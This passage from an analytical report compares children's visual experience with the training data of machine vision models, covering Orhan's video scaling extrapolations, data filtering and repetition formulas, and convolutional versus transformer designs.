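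A total of 2.3 years of video is about 20,000 hours, roughly what a child has seen shortly before turning five. Orhan concluded that generic learning methods without strong inductive biases could learn to recognise objects as well as people do from a human amount of experience.

### The same labels in both studies

The projection of 93.6% relies on 2% of the labels. With about 1%, as in the annotators' test, the same model would reach only 83.5%, below even A2. The 2021 estimate of a million years also used about 1% of the labels, so comparing it with the 2023 estimate of 2.3 years exaggerates the change.

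The change is still enormous when the labels match. By the 2023 formula, a model would reach 90% with 1% of the labels if video, parameters and pixels increased about sixfold.

| Labelled photographs | Video needed for 90%, 2021 study | Video needed for 90%, 2023 formula |
|---|---|---|
| About 1% | 0.9 million to 1.4 billion years | about 3.3 years |
| 2% | 6,400 to 2.3 million years | about 2 years |

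Researchers have measured part of the improvement. The 2021 trend lines for temporal classification and DINO both predict about 47% accuracy from 4,971 hours of video with 1% of the labels, but the largest 2023 model scored 59.8%. On the temporal classification line, gaining those extra 13 points would have taken about 70 times as much video. The 2021 extrapolation was therefore far too low for a larger model trained on larger images, even with only four times the original amount of video.

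The remaining change comes from extrapolation. For the smallest 2023 model, at 224 by 224 pixels, Orhan still estimated between 1 million and 100 million years of video, so the new training method and additional video had barely changed the estimate for a small network.

### Why multiplying matters so much

The 2023 estimate depends mainly on the fact that its formula multiplies the terms for video, model size and resolution. Doubling the term for model size therefore doubles the accuracy gained from each additional hour of video. If the terms were added instead, a larger model would score higher but would gain no more from each additional hour.

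In 2021, doubling the video alone added about 2 points. In the 2023 projections, doubling video, parameters and pixels together adds 10 to 12.

Orhan's workshop version of the study, *Scaling may be all you need for achieving human-level object recognition*, reports that purely additive formulas fit the 78 models poorly, which is evidence for multiplying the three factors. He also tried two more flexible formulas, with 8 and 10 constants, and got broadly consistent results. But both also contain products of the three factors, so they don't test what happens if the multiplying stops beyond the range of his experiments.

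Resolution is the least certain part. Orhan trained only the largest model on sharper images, and the two higher settings, 448 and 476 pixels, are nearly the same. The experiment therefore can't show whether sharper images help a large model more than a small one, so the formula is based on an assumption about this. *Self-supervised learning through the eyes of a child* gives SAYCam's resolution as 640 by 480, so a 952 by 952 frame has about three times as many pixels as the camera recorded, and some of the extra pixels would contain no new information. Enlarging an image might still help, since it gives the model more patches and therefore more computation for each object.

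The formula also has no ceiling. Because it multiplies three rising terms, each joint doubling must add at least as many points as the one before. With 2% of the labels, the step from doubled to quadrupled adds 10.5 points, so another doubling would put accuracy above 104%. The previous doubling can add at most 10.5 points, so the formula must put the largest model Orhan actually trained at 72.6% or higher, but that model scored 71.4%. An overestimate of a point or so is small, but it occurs at the top of the measured range, where the extrapolation begins.

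These results don't rule out reaching 90%. Even if each further doubling of video added only half as much as projected, about four doublings, to 9 years of video, would take the largest model past 90% with 2% of the labels. Nine years is more than a young child has seen, but far less than a million years.

The saving in video has a price in computation, because quadrupling the parameters, patches and images multiplies training compute by 64. An image of 952 by 952 pixels has 4,624 patches of the size Orhan used, and the main network processes a fifth of them. One pass through 20,000 hours, at one frame per second, then takes

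6 × (2.5 × 10⁹) × (4,624 ÷ 5) × (7.2 × 10⁷) ≈ 10²¹ FLOP

A hundred passes would take 10²³ FLOP, several times the compute used to train CLIP but a tiny fraction of that used to train Grok-3. Using more compute instead of collecting more video makes sense, because compute is much easier to obtain than years of first-person video.

### Sketches, silhouettes and noise

Both studies also used the 17 sets of altered images from Geirhos and colleagues, on which people averaged 72.3%. In the strict version, Orhan fine-tuned each model only on the 321 practice images used to prepare the human observers. In the more generous version, he added 2% of ImageNet's labels.

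In 2021, temporal classification reached 29.2% in the strict version, and Orhan estimated that it would need 33 million years of video to match people. DINO improved so little with more video that the estimate for it exceeded a trillion years. The additional labels hardly changed either estimate.

The 2023 projections look better, but only with the additional labels:

| | Years of video | Parameters | Practice images only | With 2% of ImageNet's labels |
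|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest model (measured) | 0.6 | 633 million | 28.0% | 39.0% |
| Everything increased 5-fold (projected) | 2.8 | 3.2 billion | 34.7% | 52.7% |
| Everything increased 25-fold (projected) | 14.2 | 15.8 billion | 45.0% | 70.6% |

Orhan calls the last projection human-level, though it is 1.7 points below the human average, and considers its requirements broadly within human limits. A person awake 12 hours a day would take about 28 years to see 14.2 years of continuous video. Adults have seen that much, but five-year-olds have been awake for less than a fifth of those 14.2 years, and Huber and colleagues' tests suggest they already have most of an adult's robustness.

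In the strict version, the largest model of 2023 scored 28.0%, slightly below the 29.2% of the 2021 temporal classification model, despite having four times the hours of video and seven times the parameters. The training methods probably explain this. Temporal classification had trained on frames with random blur, colour changes and conversion to grey, which resemble some of the alterations in the test, so some of its robustness came from these artificial changes. The masked autoencoders needed only random cropping, which Orhan preferred because it is closer to what a person sees, so the larger model had to learn robustness from the video alone.

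### One child's video, in the order it happened

Orhan's mixture includes video from 923 people's cameras, which is unlike what any one child sees. He defended it by citing his earlier finding that models trained on equal lengths of SAYCam or Ego4D video did about equally well on ImageNet and on altered images. *EgoBabyVLM* reports a similar result. It trained one design of vision model separately on 863 hours of BabyView and 2,550 hours of Ego4D, and the two versions scored about 51 and 53 out of 100 on a set of recognition tests that included ImageNet. A similar model trained on curated photographs scored 66. Whether a child or an adult wears the camera seems to matter much less than whether somebody selected the images.

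Children also see everything once, in order, whereas Orhan's temporal classification model went through its full video 12 times. The 2022 benchmark *How Well Do Unsupervised Learning Algorithms Model Human Real-time and Life-long Learning?* tested self-supervised methods on video from children's lives, shown in its original order. None of the methods fully matched people. Masked autoencoders, which Orhan used the following year, did substantially worse than the older methods SimCLR and MoCo-v2.

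The researchers blamed the repetitiveness of everyday video. The older methods compare each image with stored examples of different images, which seems to help when successive images are nearly identical. Orhan's projection could therefore overestimate how much video a method better suited to such footage would need. It could also be too low for a model that has to learn in a single pass, as a child does.

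### Can the recordings supply the names too?

In both of Orhan's studies, the labels came from ImageNet. A child has to learn them from what people say, and *EgoBabyVLM* shows how difficult this is for current models. The researchers trained models on BabyView's video together with transcripts of its speech, then tested them on matching words from those transcripts to pictures. On nouns, the better of the two designs was right 52.0% of the time, where guessing gives 50%. CLIP, without additional training, scored 94.6%.

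The models seem to struggle because people rarely name what the camera sees at that moment. When the researchers trained the same design on photographs with matching captions, it scored 77.5% on nouns, and when they shuffled all the captions, its score fell to chance. The models processed single frames, so they may have missed objects that came into view a few seconds before or after someone named them. They were also small, and larger models might do better. *EgoBabyVLM* also describes an earlier model that learned some pairs of words and objects from 61 hours of one child's video, though researchers still question how robust that result is.

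This makes it harder to choose between Orhan's label conditions. The 2%, about 26 photographs per category, looks modest if it stands in for names that people learned before the test. But a model trained only on first-person video would have to find those names in the speech, which models can barely do so far.

### What a few months of children's video can teach

Other visual abilities seem to need far less video. Aw, Kotar and colleagues (2026), in *Zero-shot World Models Are Developmentally Efficient Learners*, trained models with 170 million and 1 billion parameters on BabyView's 868 hours, about three months of waking experience. Each model sees one full frame and a tenth of the patches from a frame a fraction of a second later, then predicts the rest of the later frame. The first frame shows what things look like, so the later patches mainly add information about how those things moved.

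Aw and colleagues then used the trained model without labels. To find the outline of a cup, for example, they shifted one patch of the cup and checked which other parts of the predicted image moved with it. To judge depth, they had the model match the views from two side-by-side cameras, since nearby points shift more between the views than distant ones.

The model correctly picked the further of two points more than 90% of the time, and was competitive with systems trained on labelled data at tracking motion and at separating objects from their surroundings. It scored nearly perfectly on most of a new test of simple physics, such as whether an object moves when a hand pushes it. Its depth judgements were close to their best after 4.6% of training, while its ability to separate objects took about 70% of training to get that close.

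A version trained on 132 hours from a single child did about as well on most tasks, even when it went through the recordings once in roughly the order they happened. This is the best evidence so far that one child's video can be enough to learn a useful visual skill. However, Aw and colleagues had few human results to use, so they compared their model with other software, and they did not test object naming. They also note that standard self-supervised methods still do much worse when trained on children's video than on ImageNet.

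Two other groups have tried to get more recognition out of the same kind of video:

- Cai, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to See Through a Baby's Eyes*, trained models on images that went from grey to colour and from blurred to sharp, as an infant's vision does. This beat standard self-supervised training at recognising objects, including when they used video from infants' head cameras.
- *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) used eye tracking to cut out the part of each frame that toddlers were looking at. It compared these images with ones chosen by adults' gaze and by random gaze, and concluded that the toddlers' own gaze helps a model learn about objects.

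Small accuracy gains from a better method can save a lot of video. If accuracy rises 7 points with each tenfold increase in video, a method that adds 3 points reduces the video needed to reach a given accuracy by more than 60%.

### An untested projection

No one seems to have published a test of the 2023 projection. Models since trained on children's recordings fall well short of its requirements. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* (2026), for example, trained a video model with an 86-million-parameter encoder on BabyView at 224 by 224 pixels, which is closer to the networks Orhan used in 2021 than to his projection. The billion-parameter model of Aw and colleagues comes closest in size, but its images were only 256 pixels wide and it was never given a naming test.

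The main obstacle to a full test is a lack of video. The projection calls for 20,000 hours, while Orhan's collections and BabyView add up to about 5,800, of which more than 600 are films. For a partial test, researchers could train a 2.5-billion-parameter model at 952 by 952 pixels on Orhan's existing 4,971 hours, using 16 times as much compute per pass as his largest model. Comparing its score with the formula's prediction would show whether size and resolution continue to multiply the value of the same video. Training a smaller model on sharper images would take less compute and fill the largest gap in the original experiment.

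## What do data quality and repetition do to the comparison?

Researchers who discarded nearly nine-tenths of a collection of web images trained a better classifier on the remainder than on the whole collection, using the same compute. Repeating data also helps, though less than adding new data. According to a formula fitted to language models, 32 passes over a dataset help about as much as one pass over a dataset 14 times as large. CLIP learned from either 7 or 13,000 times as many images as a four-year-old has seen, depending on whether repeats are counted for the model and for the child.

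### Frames, photographs and captions

An hour of first-person video, sampled once a second, yields 3,600 images, mostly of one or two rooms. A set of 3,600 web photographs can show thousands of places, and someone chose what to show in each one. If the photographs have captions, the learner also gets names for some of the things in them. These differences probably explain much of why the models in *EgoBabyVLM* did better with curated photographs than with children's video.

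Four properties of the data are easy to confuse here:

- variety, meaning how many different objects, places and viewpoints the images show;
- correct labels or captions, meaning whether the attached words describe the image;
- match with the test, meaning how closely the training images resemble the ones in the test;
- choice by the learner, meaning whether the learner controls what it sees next, as a child does by looking, reaching and crawling.

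Most experiments on selecting data change several of these at once, so a gain in accuracy often has more than one possible cause.

### Pruning ImageNet

Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, asked how many training examples a model could do without. They first worked out the theory for a perceptron, a simple classifier that separates points with one flat boundary. When the examples are chosen at random, the perceptron's error is inversely proportional to the number of examples. Most new examples lie far from the boundary, where the perceptron already classifies them correctly, so they improve it little.

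Keeping only the examples near the boundary can make the error fall exponentially, which means that each equal addition of data cuts the error by the same fraction. But the share of examples kept has to shrink as the collection grows. If the share stays fixed, the error soon returns to the old power law. The method also needs a good guess at the boundary's position before training. If the guess is off by 10 degrees, keeping less than 24% of a large collection brings no further benefit. If it is off by 20 degrees, the limit is 46%.

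Pruning therefore reduces training compute more reliably than it reduces the number of images someone has to collect. The exponential curve includes only the examples kept after pruning, and finding them takes an ever larger collection.

The results on real images were more modest than the theory predicted. On ImageNet, the best methods used about 80% of the dataset to match the results of training on all of it. Half of ImageNet was enough to pre-train a network that then learned CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten categories. A vision transformer pre-trained on a larger version of ImageNet did as well with a tenth of CIFAR-10's training pictures as with all of them.

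Which examples to keep depends on how many there are. Sorscher and colleagues grouped similar images and called an image easy if it lay near the centre of its group and hard if it lay far out. The easy ones were often near-duplicates, and the hard ones looked unusual. The theory predicts that it is better to keep hard examples when data is plentiful and easy ones when it is scarce, because a learner can't make much use of exceptions before it has learned the basics. A network trained on CIFAR-10 showed the same pattern.

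*Data pruning and neural scaling laws* (2023) argues that pruning methods that score each example separately are generally unsuitable for keeping 30% or less of a dataset, because accuracy drops sharply. ImageNet is also hard to prune because its makers had already removed many uninformative pictures.

### Filtering billions of web images

Raw web data leaves much more room for improvement. For *DataComp* (2023), Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues collected 12.8 billion images from the web with their accompanying text. They fixed the model design, the training code and the number of images shown during training, so that only the choice of data could change the result. They tested each model on 38 tasks. On ImageNet they used zero-shot classification, in which the model picks the category name that best fits each picture without training on ImageNet's own photographs.

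The best filter kept 1.4 billion pairs, about a ninth of the unique data, and raised ImageNet accuracy from 72.3% to 79.2%. Both training runs used 12.8 billion images, counting repeats, so the model went through the filtered set about nine times. It also beat a larger model that scored 78.5% after training on another web collection with nine times the compute.

That filter combined two tests, and a smaller experiment with a pool of 1.28 billion pairs shows what each contributed:

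| Pairs kept | Number kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1.28 billion | 45.9% | 43.7% |
| Picture resembles ImageNet's training photographs | 293 million | 57.2% | 47.6% |
| Caption fits the picture | 384 million | 57.8% | 52.9% |
| Both | 140 million | 63.1% | 53.7% |

Choosing pictures that resemble ImageNet raised the ImageNet score almost as much as choosing pairs with fitting captions. On the wider set of tasks it helped less than half as much. Match with the test therefore accounts for a good part of the gain on ImageNet, and a forecaster who read that gain as better learning in general would overestimate it. (The resemblance filter also removed captions that were very short or not in English, which on its own brought some of the improvement.)

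The table leaves out the data used to train the caption filter. Gadre and colleagues judged whether captions fit their images using OpenAI's CLIP, which had already learned from 400 million image-caption pairs. A data requirement based on filtered images should include the filter's training data, at least if nobody has a suitable filter yet.

Filtering can also remove content that standard tests don't measure. Wang, Alabdulmohsin and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Pre-training to One Hundred Billion Data for Vision Language Models*, used CLIP to pick 5 billion English pairs from a far larger collection. The model trained on these pairs did better on standard tests, whose contents are mostly Western, but worse on tests of cultural diversity, than one trained on a random English sample of the same size. Whether filtering improves the data therefore depends on whose surroundings the machine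 is supposed to recognise.

### Variety and match without captions

*DINOv3* (2025) describes a vision model that Meta trained without captions. Its developers started with about 17 billion images from public Instagram posts. They clustered similar images and sampled evenly across the clusters so that common subjects did not crowd out rare ones, which left 1.7 billion images. Separately, they retrieved images that resembled those in chosen research datasets. *DINOv2* (2023) introduced this retrieval method, using ImageNet as one of the datasets and selecting 142 million images from 1.2 billion.

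The developers trained a model on each selection for the same number of steps:

| Training images | ImageNet, linear probe | ObjectNet | iNaturalist (species) | Paris landmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unselected | 84.8 | 70.3 | 70.1 | 63.3 |
| Clustering | 85.4 | 72.3 | 81.3 | 85.2 |
| Retrieval | 86.7 | 70.7 | 86.0 | 82.7 |
| Mixture used for DINOv3 | 87.2 | 72.8 | 87.0 | 85.9 |

Retrieval added 1.9 points on ImageNet but only 0.4 on ObjectNet, whose photographs are more varied. Clustering added 0.6 points on ImageNet and 2.0 on ObjectNet. This is roughly what we would expect if retrieval mainly makes the training data more similar to the test images and clustering mainly makes it more varied. The final mixture also contained ImageNet, which supplied all the images in 10% of the training steps.

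These gains can't be converted into an equivalent multiple of data, because the developers did not measure how accuracy changed with the size of each selection. The largest gain, 22.6 points on Paris landmarks, suggests the multiple could be very large for subjects that are rare in ordinary photographs and close to 1 for common ones.

In *Scaling Language-Free Visual Representation Learning*, Fan, Tong and colleagues (2025) measured what captions add to training. Earlier comparisons had not separated the effect of captions from that of the images, because CLIP-style models were trained on web images and self-supervised models mostly on ImageNet or similar collections. Fan and colleagues trained both kinds on the same 2 billion web images, using captions only for the CLIP-style models. They then connected each model to a language model and asked questions about pictures. Small models did better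 with captions, but from 5 billion parameters upward, the models without captions did better on average.

Captions therefore seem to reduce the model size needed more than they add knowledge that images lack. The comparison isn't entirely label-free, though, because the attached language model had learned from a lot of text and from example questions and answers about pictures.

The same experiments show that the composition of the images matters. Models that saw a higher proportion of images with text became better at reading signs and charts. Models trained for 300 passes on ImageNet alone did worse on every measure than those trained on the web images, and making the ImageNet models larger did not help.

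Even a careful count of selected images is of little use unless the training method stays the same. *Vision Pretraining for Dense Spatial Perception* (2026) reports that a model trained on about a tenth as many images as DINOv3 matched or surpassed it on tasks such as outlining objects and judging depth. The model's developers attribute this result to the training objective.

### What a repeat is worth

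Most of these experiments showed the selected data several times, so they depend on how much a model can learn from seeing an image again. The best-known answer comes from text. Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, some of them for as many as 1,500 passes over the same words. They used the results to estimate effective data, the amount of fresh data that would teach a model as much as the repeated data did:

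effective data = U + U × R* × (1 − e^(−R/R*))

U is the amount of unique data and R is the number of repeats after the first pass. R* is a constant that sets how quickly repeats lose value. Muennighoff and colleagues found it to be about 15, so each further pass is worth about 6% less than the one before.

For four passes, R is 3, and the formula gives 1 + 15 × (1 − e^(−3/15)) = 3.7 times the unique data. Other values follow in the same way:

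| Passes over the data | Worth in fresh passes |
|---|---|
| 4 | 3.7 |
| 16 | 10.5 |
| 32 | 14.1 |
| 100 | 16.0 |

Repeating data a few times raises a model's loss (a measure of prediction error) only slightly compared with training on the same amount of new data. In one pair of runs, a model with 8.7 billion parameters went through 44 billion tokens four times, and its final loss was only 0.5% higher than after one pass through 178 billion tokens. However long training lasts, repeating a dataset can never help more than one pass through 16 times as much unique data.

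The formula also explains why DataComp's filter worked despite keeping so little data. Nine passes over 1.4 billion pairs count as about 10 billion fresh pairs, roughly a fifth fewer than the 12.8 billion shown in training. The better captions more than made up for that loss.

Hestness and colleagues' learning curve implies that classifiers need 80 times ImageNet's data to reach 5% error. That increase has to come from new images. Forecasters can't use the formula to count repeated passes over ImageNet toward it, because researchers normally train ImageNet classifiers for dozens of passes, and a curve measured on such classifiers already includes most of the benefit of repetition.

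### A half-life for image data

Goyal, Maini and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering*, studied repetition in CLIP-style models, using 128 million image-caption pairs from DataComp's collection. They compared training on the whole pool with training on only the 10% of pairs whose captions fit best. After 128 million training images, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered pairs scored 7.5 points higher, averaged over 18 tasks. This lead shrank with further training, and after about 450 million images the model trained on the whole pool scored higher, because the other model had by then seen each filtered pair about 35 times.

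To predict such reversals, they ranked the pairs by quality, trained models on separate groups of about 12.8 million pairs, and fitted a power law for each group. The exponent was −0.18 for the best tenth and −0.10 for the fourth-best tenth. If we ignore the error floor, halving the error takes 47 times as much data from the best tenth, or about 1,000 times as much from the fourth-best.

They then let the exponent itself shrink with repetition:

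b after k repeats = b × (1/2)^(k/τ)

The constant τ is a half-life, the number of repeats after which a sample is half as useful as it was at first. After four passes, the best tenth of the data was less useful than the fourth-best tenth had been on its first pass. With the exponents above, this implies a half-life of less than five passes.

The best filter therefore depends on the compute budget. According to the fitted curves, ImageNet accuracy is highest when keeping the top 10% of the pool for training runs that process up to 100 million images, the top 20% for runs between 100 and 350 million, and the top 30% beyond that. Somebody with ten times the compute should accept worse data, so an estimate of the data needed for human-level vision can't use quality and compute as separate inputs.

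DataComp found that the ranking of filters stayed much the same at every scale, but it did not test what happens with more repetition. The number of images shown always equalled the size of the pool, so a filter that kept 11% of the pairs led to about nine passes over them, whether the pool was large or small.

Goyal and colleagues also object to counting effective data when its quality varies. In their analysis of a mixture, the better and worse parts lose usefulness at different rates during training, so the usefulness of the whole changes in a way that a single total can't capture. The objection doesn't affect Muennighoff and colleagues' own result, since they treated all their text as equal in quality.

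### A billion images, a hundred times

Wang and colleagues' experiments make it possible to check whether a formula fitted to text also works for images. They trained models on random samples of 1 billion, 10 billion and 100 billion image-text pairs, with almost no filtering, and showed each model up to 100 billion images. Because the samples come from the same collection, only the number of unique pairs differs. The last column applies the text formula to their largest model design.

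| Unique pairs | Passes | ImageNet accuracy | Effective data by the text formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 billion | 1 | 70.5% | 10 billion |
| 1 billion | 33 | 71.0% | 14 billion |
| 1 billion | 100 | 70.4% | 16 billion |
| 33 billion | 1 | 73.4% | 33 billion |
| 10 billion | 10 | 74.4% | 78 billion |
| 100 billion | 1 | 75.1% | 100 billion |

The formula puts five of the six results in the right order, which is impressive given that its constant came from predicting words. Judging by the scores for fresh data, 33 passes over 1 billion pairs were worth about 12 billion fresh pairs, while the formula predicts 14 billion. The exception is the run with 100 passes, which scored 0.6 points below the run with 33. That difference could be chance, or the extra passes could have done harm.

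The fresh-data scores also allow a rough estimate of how much extra data would match the benefit of filtering. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points between 10 and 33 billion pairs. At that rate, matching DataComp's 6.9-point gain from filtering would take about 17 times as many unfiltered pairs. The two studies used different models and languages, so the true figure could easily be several times higher or lower.

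Goyal and colleagues' theory is less accurate here. They propose that the half-life grows in proportion to the size of the pool, because CLIP-style training compares each image with the captions of others, and a bigger pool offers more comparisons. A pool of 1 billion would then have a half-life of more than 300 passes, and 33 passes would be nearly as good as fresh data. But 33 passes scored 2.4 points lower than fresh data. They had warned that their constants might not hold for pools a hundred times as large.

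Even mild repetition of training data lowers accuracy on rare subjects, because repeated examples can't replace unfamiliar ones. Wang and colleagues tested whether a medium-sized model could identify where household photographs from around the world came from. It was right 41.7% of the time after one pass over 100 billion pairs, and 35.9% of the time after ten passes over 10 billion. On ImageNet, the same change in the data lowered the largest model's accuracy by only 0.7 points.

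### When repeats start to hurt

Muennighoff and colleagues' formula can only rise, so it cannot represent damage from too many passes over the training data. They knew of this problem, since some of their own models, including ones that made 44 passes, got worse partway through training. The usual cause is overfitting, in which a model learns the peculiarities of its training examples and does worse on new ones. *Improving Data-Constrained Scaling with Hyperparameter Transfer and Ensembling* (2026) makes the same criticism and studies ensembling, which combines the outputs of several models trained on the same limited data.

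The point at which repetition starts to do harm seems to depend on both the dataset and the model. *Larger Datasets Can Be Repeated More* (2025) calculates, for linear regression (fitting a straight-line relationship), how much larger a dataset would have to be for one pass to match several passes over the original. It supports the result with experiments on language models. The number of times data can be repeated with almost no harm depends on the size of the dataset and how its contents are distributed. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) reports that the harm grows faster than the number of repeats, and most steeply for large models with little unique data.

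In *Practical Scaling Laws*, Bryant (2026) accounts for overfitting by counting the total examples shown separately from the unique examples, and tests the resulting formula on vision as well as language. As data becomes more expensive, the optimal choice under the formula shifts toward smaller datasets and more passes over them. That suits first-person video, which is much harder to collect than web photographs.

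Slightly altering the repeated examples can also delay the damage. *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields* (2025) trained models of the forces between atoms for 100 passes over 1% of a dataset. Progress fell behind the expected trend late in training when the repeats were exact, but not when they were altered. Modeling these forces is very different from vision, but altered copies resemble a child's experience more than exact copies do.

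### The same cup from many angles

An infant's visual experience is extremely repetitive by any of these measures. *A Developmental Approach to Machine Learning?* describes head-camera recordings in which three people account for about 80% of the faces an infant sees in the first year. Similarly, in recordings of 147 mealtimes with infants aged 8 to 10 months, a few kinds of object were present nearly all the time and most kinds were rare.

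Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, but an infant never sees exactly the same image twice. If a child sees one cup 10,000 times, the angle and light change between views, and a hand sometimes covers the handle. Under the text formula, those views count as at most 16 images if they are treated as repeats, or 10,000 if each is treated as new.

The right count depends on what the child is learning. Seeing 10,000 views of one cup gives the child many examples of how an object's appearance changes as it turns or moves away, but something closer to a single example of what cups have in common. ImageNet mostly tests knowledge of what members of a category have in common, since each photograph usually shows a different cup or dog.

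Experiments with machines fit this distinction fairly well. Aw and colleagues' model learned about depth and motion almost as well from one child's video as from many children's. Its training task, predicting one frame from another, only works if the two frames are similar. Repetitive video has made it harder for models to learn to recognise categories, as the low scores in *EgoBabyVLM* suggest.

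Children still learn categories from this skewed experience, and they need few names to do it. Clerkin and Smith (2022), in *Real-world statistics at two timescales and a mechanism for infant learning*, counted how often infants saw objects, heard their names, and experienced both together. Infants connect some names with objects before their first birthday, although they hear any one name infrequently. Clerkin and Smith argue that the timing of these experiences suits a known way the cortex forms lasting memories from very few pairings.

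One reading is that long familiarity with a cup prepares a child to learn the word "cup" from a handful of examples, much as self-supervised training prepares a network to learn from a few labels. But the study measured infants' experience without changing it, so it can't show that they would learn fewer words from more varied surroundings.

Children's robust vision is another reason to doubt that their views are mere repeats. *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* finds that the penalty for repeating data is heaviest when a large model has little unique data. A brain with some 10¹⁴ synapses for vision looking at the same few rooms would be an extreme case, yet five-year-olds recognise distorted pictures almost as robustly as adults, with no sign of such a penalty. Either the small differences between views matter a lot, or brains resist overfitting in ways that current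 networks don't.

### Where the child looks

A head camera records much more than the child wearing it attends to. In *Selective Attention in Early Word Learning*, researchers tracked infants' eyes as they watched scenes filmed from a child's point of view, at moments when a parent was naming something. The infants looked at only a small subset of the visible objects, and different infants chose different ones, so the same hour of video would give each child different training data.

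Infants in the study were much more likely to look at the named object if it was large and near the centre of the scene. Neither hearing the name nor already knowing the object seemed to affect where they looked, so the study gives little support to the idea that infants seek out whatever they most need to learn.

In ordinary life, though, infants have some control over what is large and central in their view. They can make a spoon fill it by picking the spoon up and holding it close. Infants watching a recorded scene can't do this, so the study could have missed the most important way children select their own data. The finding that toddlers' own gaze helps models learn about objects does suggest that their choices are useful for learning.

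Filters for web images are a poor substitute for choosing examples during training, because they run once beforehand and ignore what the model has already learned. Sorscher and colleagues' theory suggests that a fixed choice is a mistake, since the best examples change from easy to hard as data accumulates. No one yet knows how much first-person video a learner could save by choosing as it goes.

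### Three ways to count CLIP's images

CLIP was trained on 400 million images, each shown 32 times. That amounts to 400 million images if only unique images count, 12.8 billion if every showing counts, and 5.6 billion by the text formula. Extending Goyal and colleagues' half-life to a pool of this size would give a figure closer to 12.8 billion.

A four-year-old's visual experience can be counted in the same three ways. At one frame per waking second, the child has seen 58 million frames. If only one frame a minute is new, the child has seen 960,000 unique images. If the other 59 frames in each minute count as repeats, the text formula makes the total equivalent to about 15 million unique images.

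| What counts | CLIP | Four-year-old | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unique images | 400 million | 960,000 | 420 |
| Effective data, text formula | 5.6 billion | 15 million | 370 |
| Every image shown | 12.8 billion | 58 million | 220 |

CLIP had a few hundred times as much data as the child, whether repeats are counted for both or for neither. If repeats are counted only for the child, the ratio falls to 7, and if they are counted only for CLIP, it rises to 13,000. A comparison that doesn't state how it treats repeats on each side can therefore be off by a factor of nearly 2,000, even before accounting for captions, variety or where the child was looking.

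## How far do architecture and learning method shift the requirement?

Two vision transformers reached just over 90% accuracy on ImageNet with the same amount of training compute, but one processed 16 billion images and the other 40 billion. They differed mainly in the size and proportions of the network. A data or compute requirement therefore applies only to a particular learner, and researchers keep improving the learners. By three estimates, better designs and training methods cut the compute needed for a given accuracy by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5 a year in the decade after AlexNet. These improvements reduced the number of unique images needed by much less, and possibly not at all.

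### What convolutional networks take for granted

Each layer of a convolutional network applies the same filters across its whole input, and each output depends only on the pixels under the filter. This builds in the assumptions that nearby pixels belong together and that a pattern means the same thing wherever it appears. In a vision transformer, each patch can use information from every other patch, starting in the first layer. The patches' position labels initially contain no information about the layout, so the network has to learn from images which patches are neighbours.

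Dosovitskiy and colleagues tested how much these assumptions help by training both designs on random samples of 9, 30 and 90 million labelled photographs, and on the full set of 303 million. With 9 million, a small transformer did much worse than ResNet-50, a convolutional network of similar speed. With 90 million or more, the transformer did better. A larger pair of networks showed the same reversal. With enough photographs, the transformers learned much of what convolutional networks have built in. By the end of training, neighbouring patches had similar position labels, and parts of the early layers drew only on nearby patches, much as a filter does.

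When Dosovitskiy and colleagues compared transformers with convolutional networks under controlled conditions, the transformers needed a quarter to a half of the compute for the same accuracy. One transformer reached 87.8% on ImageNet with a fifteenth of the chip time that a large convolutional network had needed for 87.5%, but those two networks also differed in their training schedules and settings.

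Even that advantage may have come from weak opponents. *A ConvNet for the 2020s*, which appeared in 2022, describes a purely convolutional network that competes with leading transformers and mostly combines design choices that researchers had already tried separately. Then Smith, Brock and colleagues (2023), in *ConvNets Match Vision Transformers at Scale*, trained NFNets, a convolutional family from 2021, on about 4 billion labelled images. They compared the chip time with their estimates for the best transformers:

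| Model | Design | ImageNet accuracy | Core hours on Google's TPU-v4 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| NFNet-F7+ | Convolutional | 90.4% | 110,000 |
| ViT-g | Transformer | 90.2% | 120,000 |
| SoViT-400m | Transformer | 90.3% | 130,000 |
| ViT-G | Transformer | 90.45% | 280,000 |

Which of the top two models needs less compute depends on the chip. NFNets suit the TPU-v4, but on the older TPU-v3 the largest one would need about 250,000 core hours (the paper prints 250, evidently missing a "k"), compared with 210,000 for ViT-g. The fairest reading is a tie, though ImageNet's wrong and ambiguous labels could hide a real difference at this level of accuracy.

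Transformers are still the usual choice for large vision models, including DINOv3 and Fan and colleagues' 2025 caption-free models. Their popularity is weak evidence of efficiency, because they also have a practical advantage. As Smith and colleagues acknowledge, developers can use similar components for images and text. The 2023 comparison still seems to be the best evidence on efficiency. For a forecast that assumes billions of training images, choosing between the two designs probably changes the compute by less than a factor of four, though the choice matters more with only a few million images.

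### Dividing compute between the network and the images

Zhai and colleagues trained vision transformers with between 5 million and 2 billion parameters on between 1 million and 3 billion images. The best results at each compute budget followed this formula:

error = a × (C + d)⁻ᵇ + c

C is training compute and c is the error floor. The constant d corrects the curve for tiny models, which do better than a plain power law predicts because guesses are sometimes right.

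The formula holds only if the network and the training set grow along with the compute. On a test that gave it ten labelled photographs per category, a transformer with 303 million parameters got stuck at 27% error when trained on only 30 million images, however long it trained, but reached 19% with larger datasets. The smallest transformer did equally badly whichever dataset it was trained on. A forecaster who had tested only that model would have concluded that more data doesn't help, and one who had tested the larger model only on 30 million images would have concluded that more compute doesn't help.

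Larger networks also need to see fewer images. The smallest transformer had to see nearly 100 times as many images as the 303-million-parameter one to match it with ten labels per category, and about 20 times as many when both were fine-tuned on all of ImageNet. But the larger network uses 49 times as much compute per image, so in total it needed about half as much compute as the smallest one on the ten-label test and about 2.5 times as much with fine-tuning. Changing the size of the network can therefore change the number of images needed much more than the total compute.

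Alabdulmohsin, Zhai and colleagues (2023), in *Getting ViT in Shape*, worked out how best to divide a fixed amount of compute. For each dimension of the network, such as its number of layers, they fitted

error = α × x⁻ᵃ + (β × xᵇ + ξ) × t⁻ᶜ + floor

where x is the dimension and t the compute. The first term falls as the network grows. The second rises, because a larger network gets through fewer images with the same compute. The best size balances the two.

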